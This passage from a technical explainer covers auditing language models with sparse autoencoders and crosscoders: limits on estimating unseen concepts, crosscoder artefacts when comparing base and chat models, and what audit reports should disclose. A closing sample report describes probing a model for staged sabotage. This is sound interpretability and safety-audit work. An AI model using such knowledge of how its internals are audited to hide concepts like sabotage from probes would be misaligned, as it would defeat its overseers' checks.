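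The auditor can't tell from this how many concepts are unseen. The 3% could belong to about 1,000 concepts that each account for 3 occurrences in 100,000. If there were another 3 million concepts that each accounted for one occurrence in 10 billion, they would raise the unseen share by only 0.03 percentage points and add about three concepts to the 300 that appear once. The sample would look almost the same, although the number of unseen concepts would be 3,000 times as large. The auditor therefore can't use any sample of this size to put an upper limit on that number.

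Applying the formula to latents would miss any concept without a latent, because such a concept can never appear in a sample of active latents, however often it occurs in the text. The estimate would cover only latents in the dictionary that haven't yet been active, and the auditor already knows how many of those there are.

Both methods assume independent observations, but tokens come in documents, and a document that mentions a nerve agent once will probably mention it again. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and each document about the concept mentions it 50 times. Finding no instances would show that fewer than about 3 documents in 10,000 are about the concept. The concept could still occur up to 15 times per million tokens, which is 50 times the limit from the simple formula.

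Clustering also makes the Good-Turing estimate too optimistic. If every concept that appears is repeated within its document, none appears exactly once, and the estimated unseen share is zero. Counting documents instead of tokens largely solves both problems, as long as the documents are independent. For an AI agent's transcripts, the right unit may be larger than one transcript, since hundreds can come from the same task template.

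### Comparing two models

Suppose an auditor trains one SAE on each of two models and finds more latents in the second. The auditor has to rule out differences between the SAEs before attributing the higher count to the models. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching average sparsity, data and the way reconstructions are inserted back into the model. The layer and the reconstruction error should match too. If SAEs of equal width have different reconstruction errors, the auditor should report the counts at several error levels.

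As a control, auditors can compare a model with itself by training a dictionary on it more than once. In repeat runs on GPT-2, only about 75% of latents had a match in another run, so a quarter of them would have looked new even though the model was the same. A difference between two models means little unless the share of unmatched latents is clearly higher than the share found in repeat runs on one model.

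Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models. It gives each latent one score but a separate direction for each model, and rebuilds both sets of activations from the same scores. If a latent's direction for one model has length zero, the latent appears to belong only to the other model. Researchers have used crosscoders to look for concepts that a model acquired when its developer turned it from a text predictor (the base model) into a chat assistant.

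Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of these latents can be artefacts of the training loss. For a latent with score $z$ and directions $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$, the usual L1 penalty is

$$\lambda\,z\,\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

This penalty can erase a weak direction, an effect called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature that is either on or off adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. With squared error and $\lambda=0.5$, the best reconstruction shortens each vector by $\lambda/2$, or 0.25, stopping at zero. The chat vector shrinks to length 0.75 and the base vector to 0. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although both models have the feature.

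The penalty also permits latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared latent into two, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. If both have the same score as the original, the total penalty is unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor one shared latent over two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with practically identical directions.

Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is needed to explain each model's activations. For each model $m$, it finds the multiplier

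$$\beta^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\big\lVert \beta\,z_i\,d^{\text{chat}}-x_i^{m}\big\rVert^2$$

and then calculates $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction detects decoupling, and repeating it on the reconstruction error detects shrinkage.

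Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most of them failed the test. The researchers also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalize the length of directions. It had far fewer apparently chat-only latents, but most of them were genuine. An auditor who counted exclusive latents would have preferred the L1 crosscoder, even though it was less reliable.

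The researchers also checked whether these latents explain how the two models behave. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions remained from the original chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With L1, the latents that looked more exclusive were no more useful. Even with all its latents, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses. The reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference as the latents did, so even the better count leaves out a large part of what changed.

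Crosscoders can make the opposite mistake when the two models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder classified 18,940 latents as shared, but many of them had nearly perpendicular or even opposite directions in the two models. The researchers conclude that standard crosscoders overstate what such models share. Direction is weaker evidence here than for two versions of one model, because separately trained networks could represent the same concept in different directions.

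Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias towards shared latents by reserving some latents for each model before training. In synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. They consider that a good trade for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than checking a false alarm. However, the number of exclusive latents is now a setting, so the 5% they reserved for exclusive features in their crosscoder for a Llama and a Qwen model is not a finding about the models.

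The contents of the reserved latents are more informative. For instance, one Qwen latent controls how closely the model follows Chinese Communist Party narratives. The researchers also devised a check that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a latent's direction. They then steered both models and had a third model judge how similar the effects were. If the effect doesn't transfer, the latent is more likely to be exclusive to the first model.

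An auditor can also use the reference list to test a claim that compares coverage of a stated field. Suppose the auditor finds 48 of the 60 security topics in model A's dictionary and 40 in model B's. Because both dictionaries are checked against the same topics, the comparison depends on the topics found in only one of them. If 10 appear only in A's and 2 only in B's, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time if neither dictionary had an advantage. That is moderate evidence that A's dictionary covers the list better. To extend the claim to the models themselves, the auditor has to show with probes that model B lacks the topics its dictionary missed.

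### Total claims

To claim a total, an auditor needs a count of individual concepts, rather than combinations of them, and that count has to level off as the dictionary widens and the tolerance shrinks. Until someone finds such a plateau, an auditor has no sound basis for saying that a model has *N* concepts, and would do better to report recall on a stated list of concepts.

### What an audit report should disclose

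Readers can judge most claims about latents if the report gives:

- the model version, the layer and the type of SAE
- the width, the number of alive latents, and the number of tokens and documents used to decide which were alive
- the average number of active latents, the explained variance, and the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions
- the source and amount of the SAE's training text
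- the share of latents that recur with another seed, and the results of the same search on an untrained or partly random SAE
- the source of the reference list, how the auditor sampled it, the rule for a match, the number found and the interval
- the probe results for every concept that had no latent, including performance on new kinds of examples

Consider a hypothetical report with this claim:

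> Our dictionary contains 12 million features, covers 80% of the model's concepts and has no feature for sabotage.

With suitable evidence, the auditor could replace it with this one:

> We searched an SAE with 34 million latents, 12 million of them alive, at the model's middle layer. We drew 60 topics at random from a catalogue of 900 in computer security, all of which the model could explain when we asked. For 48 of them (80%, 95% interval 68% to 88%), we found latents that passed our tests of specificity and causal effect. Probes detected 11 of the other 12. We found no latent for sabotage, but a probe detected staged sabotage in new scenarios with an AUC of 0.97, so the activations contain information about it. We have no estimate of how many concepts the model has.
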